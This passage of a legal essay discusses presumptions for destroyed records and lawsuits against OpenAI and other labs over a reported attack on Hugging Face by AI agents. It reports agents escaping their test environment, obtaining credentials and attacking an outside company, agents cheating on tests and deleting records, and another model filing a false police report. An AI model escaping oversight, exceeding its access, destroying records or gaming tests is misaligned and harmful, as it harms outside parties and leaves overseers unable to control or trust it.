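Missing records can count against the party that should have had them. In US federal courts, if a judge finds that a party destroyed electronic records to keep them from the other side, the judge may presume that the records were unfavourable to the party that destroyed them. If the loss was careless, the judge may only make up for the other side's disadvantage. The duty to preserve records begins when a party should expect a lawsuit, so a company that routinely deletes its traces after a week may face no penalty for those it deleted before then.

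The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. If a manufacturer fails to produce evidence that a court has ordered, the court must presume that the product was defective, though the manufacturer can try to prove otherwise. The directive protects only individuals, so the company in the purchase could not claim under it.

These presumptions seem compatible with the rule that uncertainty should never increase an agent's blame, because that rule is about an investigator's ignorance in general. If a company could reduce its liability by destroying its logs, it would have a reason to do so, and a presumption against it removes that reason. The presumption is harder to justify when an agent deleted the records despite the company's reasonable precautions.

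### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. It argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous, and did so in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped the test environment.

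The complaint refers to "OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face" and treats the agents' actions as the company's own, so this argument doesn't depend on which agent asked for credentials or which one ran the first command. The causal question is then whether the attack would have happened if OpenAI had isolated or monitored the agents properly. That is much easier to answer than whether one message led to another, since agents without a route to the internet could not have reached Hugging Face.

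Foreseeability resembles Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame, measured by what OpenAI should have known before the attack. The most useful records may therefore be those that show how its staff responded to the early signs of a message board in May and June. The state would still have to show that these signs pointed to an attack on an outside company and not just to agents cheating on a test.

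The state also alleges that OpenAI misled the public with assurances that it tested its models under strict control. This claim depends on what OpenAI promised and what it did, so the state might succeed with it even if nobody could reconstruct the attack.

The two sides also disagree about records. According to the California Attorney General, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents. It allegedly answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that OpenAI replied that it had published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one and notified the organisations affected. OpenAI also objected that the suit singles it out for a problem every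 major AI laboratory has found. The state wants a court order against the alleged practices, the return of money people and organisations lost, and penalties of $2,500 per violation.

Four days earlier, several nonprofits had brought a broader case under the same unfair competition law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. It starts with the July attack, which involved only OpenAI's agents, and adds incidents involving other companies' models, including a false report to the police in Philadelphia. For the other defendants, the trace of the July attack is evidence of a general danger rather than of anything their own agents did.
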